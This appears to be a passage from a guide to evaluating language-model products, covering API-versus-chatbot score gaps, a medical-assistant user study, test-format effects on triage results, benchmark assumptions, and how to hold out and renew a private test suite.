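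The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six covered general abilities such as mathematics and common sense, and the researchers cut these from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. The researchers asked every question five times on each side, each time in a new chat with memory switched off. They disabled web search where they could, and asked Gemini not to use it. They sent the prompts to both sides within seconds of each other so that an update couldn't affect only one.

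Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbots, with a standard error of 1.1. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Individual results differed much more, with GPT-5.4 Thinking scoring 19 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model works out what a word refers to. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

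The order of the models changed too. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the chatbot. Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and chatbot results averaged only 0.52. It was lowest where the models were close together:

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
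| MMLU (general knowledge) | About 92% to 96% | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | About 12% to 63% | 0.96 |

When seven models score within four points of each other, a small change in the evaluation setup can reorder them, which is a practical reason to distrust rankings on saturated benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding instructions believed to be the chatbots' own lowered the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count gaps in either direction as positive, and they cover only five of the systems.) Changing the temperature and similar sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. The cause of the gap remains unknown. Some of it could come from the chatbots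 and the API running slightly different models, since the providers don't reveal exactly which model answers in a chatbot.

A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff should therefore test the chatbot itself. API scores are more relevant to the documents team, which uses the API, but the benchmark didn't include the instructions, passages and code that the team adds.

### When people use the model

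A benchmark usually gives the model a complete question and scores the reply, but people leave things out, misunderstand answers and sometimes ignore good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses, naming the care they would seek and the conditions they had considered.

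| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they worked without participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in the participants' final answers were correct. Small differences in wording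 could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted these failures. The models answered 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

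Patients may also need help describing their problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that benchmark cases are already organized, whereas a doctor has to ask questions to find out what matters. It cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients. A test that gives the model a complete case therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

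The participants in the randomised study were acting out written scenarios, and real illness might make people more careful or more confused. The models are also old. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was 21 months old when the study appeared. Today's models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the 34.5% is weak evidence about a current product. The finding that a model can score far higher on its own than its users do with its help is more likely to hold for newer models, but a team would have to measure the gap for its own product.

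This delay is typical of medical research. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records and found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). They attribute the delay more to the choice of model than to the time a trial takes, because 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates. Trials of current model families were no further behind than other studies, but there were only 22 such trials.

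### When the test format makes models look worse

A poor match between test and use can also lower a score. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts made the model choose one of four letters and told it to do so even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the effect of this format on five models. For a severe asthma attack, these were the shares of 25 runs that scored as recommending emergency care:

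| Model | Choice of four letters | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The asthma case was the most extreme. Across 17 scenarios, replacing the exam format with messages like those a patient might write raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the original study's prompts step by step, some results improved and others got worse.

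The title therefore claims more than the experiments show. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, language models wrote the scenarios, and nobody could ask or answer a follow-up question. The asthma result is still a good warning for product teams. If the documents assistant gives employees its answers as free text, the team shouldn't judge it by making it choose A, B, C or D.

### Bad benchmarks or unstated assumptions

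Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that such gaps come from the assumptions every test makes about who writes the questions, how the conversation goes and who acts on the answer, rather than from poor benchmark design. In their view, the harm comes from leaving these assumptions unstated, because readers then can't tell whether a score applies to their own case.

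They distinguish two kinds. A researcher can check task assumptions by looking at conversations, for example to see whether patients write like the doctors who wrote the test. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, so checking them takes a study of behaviour. To illustrate this, Raman and colleagues split up the fall from 95% to 34% in the medical study:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
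|---|---|---|
| Full scenario written by doctors | 95% | |
| Single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Whole conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

By this count, a better benchmark could have revealed 31 of the 61 points, and only a study of people's decisions could have revealed the other 30. The split is rough because making the changes in a different order could alter the individual losses, and the figures come from three old models in a single study.

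The argument is convincing for the last 30 points, since no set of questions and answers can show whether a patient will follow good advice. It is weaker for the first 31, because a benchmark made of complete, doctor-written cases is a poor test of a product for patients, even if its creators state that assumption clearly. Raman and colleagues also treat coding as a field where tests represent real use well, but in METR's study, project maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

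Listing the assumptions is useful whichever side is right. Raman and colleagues propose a form for this, called a BenchmarkCard, which the benchmark's creators fill in once and each team compares with its own product. They haven't yet tested whether it leads to better decisions. For the documents assistant, the comparison might look like this:

| Typical benchmark | Documents assistant | How to check the difference |
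|---|---|---|
| Researchers write clear questions | Employees write "notice for baby leave" | Run real questions from traces |
| One question and one answer | Employees ask follow-up questions | Test whole conversations |
| The model's answer is final | An employee interprets the answer | Ask employees what they would do next |
| A correct answer counts as success | Employees need to apply on time | Count late applications before and after launch |

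The third check can be small. The team gives each of 20 employees a written situation and asks them to use the assistant to find the date by which they must apply for leave. Suppose the assistant gives the right date for 19 of the 20 situations when it receives the full text, but only 12 employees find the right date. A model with a higher benchmark score is unlikely to close that gap. The team should read the eight failed conversations and see whether the assistant should have asked when the leave starts.

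Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, discuss more than two dozen other examples, including a hospital's sepsis warning system that missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. They want evaluators to measure how a system changes people's ability to reach their goals, including what people can do later without the system. But they selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so their list can't show how often a high score leads to a bad product.

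### What public scores are good for

Public benchmarks let outsiders compare models under the same conditions and check a provider's figures, which a company's private tests don't allow. Kearns (2025) adds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the faults of individual benchmarks matter less when several of them measure the same ability. That works if the faults are unrelated. Averaging five mathematics benchmarks reduces the effect of a few wrong answer keys, but it doesn't help if a model's training data contained all five.

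Public scores can also save time by narrowing the choice of models. Suppose ten models could run the documents assistant. At the invented prices from earlier, testing one on the full suite costs $54, and reading all its answers takes the specialist 30 hours. Testing all ten would cost only $540, but the reading would take 300 hours. If public scores reduce the list to three, the reading takes 90 hours.

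The team should start with the benchmarks most like its own task, such as answering from long documents in German and Polish, and ignore those for competition mathematics. It can drop models that are far behind on several of these benchmarks. It should keep models within a few points of the leader, because the API study shows that such small differences can easily change. The team should then use its own tests to choose among the remaining models.

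Benchmarks can also be made more realistic. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

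A client can understand this score more easily than one based on exam questions. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that agents have become much better at doing complete pieces of paid work. But the documents team can't learn from the index whether a model will notice that a handbook is out of date, so even a realistic benchmark doesn't replace the team's own tests.

### How a private test suite wears out

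A private suite avoids most of the problems of public benchmarks at first, but it loses value with use. Each time developers choose a prompt by its score, they favour prompts that suit those particular cases. Bean and colleagues note in their review of benchmarks that developers can overfit to public benchmarks in the same way, without cheating, by keeping the methods that work on a popular test.

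Luck alone can have a large effect. Take the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts, any two of which get different verdicts on 10 of the same 100 cases. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 points. Each prompt contributes half of the variance, so its own score varies by 3.2 / √2, or about 2.2 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will look 1.87 × 2.2, or about 4 points, better than it is. The effect grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of cases:

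| Equally good prompts tried | Average overestimate, 100 cases | Average overestimate, 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 20 prompts is truly three points better than the rest, it will score best on the 100 cases only about a third of the time. A similar problem arises when a team repeatedly changes one prompt over several months and keeps every change that raises the score.

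Answers can also leak from a private test suite. A developer may copy a difficult test case into the prompt as an example, and the assistant will then get it right. Someone may also save the test cases and their reference answers in a company folder that the assistant searches, where the retriever could find them. The team should keep the suite outside the search index and check from time to time that no test question appears in the prompt.

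### Held-out cases and renewal

The remedy for overfitting is to keep some cases out of development. The documents team could use 200 of its 300 cases for everyday work and hold out the 100 it reserves for releases. Developers would try their 20 prompts on the 200 cases and choose one, and the team would then run that prompt and the current one on the held-out cases. Because those cases played no part in the choice, the chosen prompt's lucky results on the other 200 wouldn't carry over.

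All phrasings of one question must go into the same group. If developers have spent a week on "How much notice does parental leave require?", then "notice for parental leave??" barely tests anything new. Dividing the cases by policy or by the document that contains the answer is safer.

Held-out cases also become less useful with repeated use. If the team runs all 20 prompts on them and picks the best, it has the same problem as before. Once a developer reads a failed case to fix it, that case belongs in the development group. The team should therefore limit the held-out run to one or two candidates per release and record each run. The specialist can read the failures and tell the developers only what type they are, such as "two answers used an outdated document".

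Comparing the two groups over time can reveal overfitting. Suppose both had a pass rate of 80% in January, and by June the rate is 91% on the development cases but 84% on the held-out cases. With so few cases, a seven-point gap would arise by chance about one time in ten, so one comparison isn't conclusive. If the gap grows with each release, the team should trust the smaller gain on the held-out cases and replace some of the cases.

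Regular renewal also keeps the suite in line with the product. Employees start asking about new subjects, and a reference answer of "twelve weeks" becomes wrong the day the company changes the rule. Every three months, the team could move the 25 oldest held-out cases into development and replace them with 25 random questions from recent traces. At 20 minutes per case, this would take the specialist a little over eight hours each time and replace the whole held-out group within a year. Must-pass tests, such as the one for a colleague's sick leave, stay in the suite permanently.

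New cases may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so the pass rate can change even if the assistant doesn't. When the team replaces cases, it should run the current version of the assistant on both sets. If that version scores 84% on the old set and 79% on the new one, the five-point difference comes from the cases or from chance, and the next version has to beat 79%.
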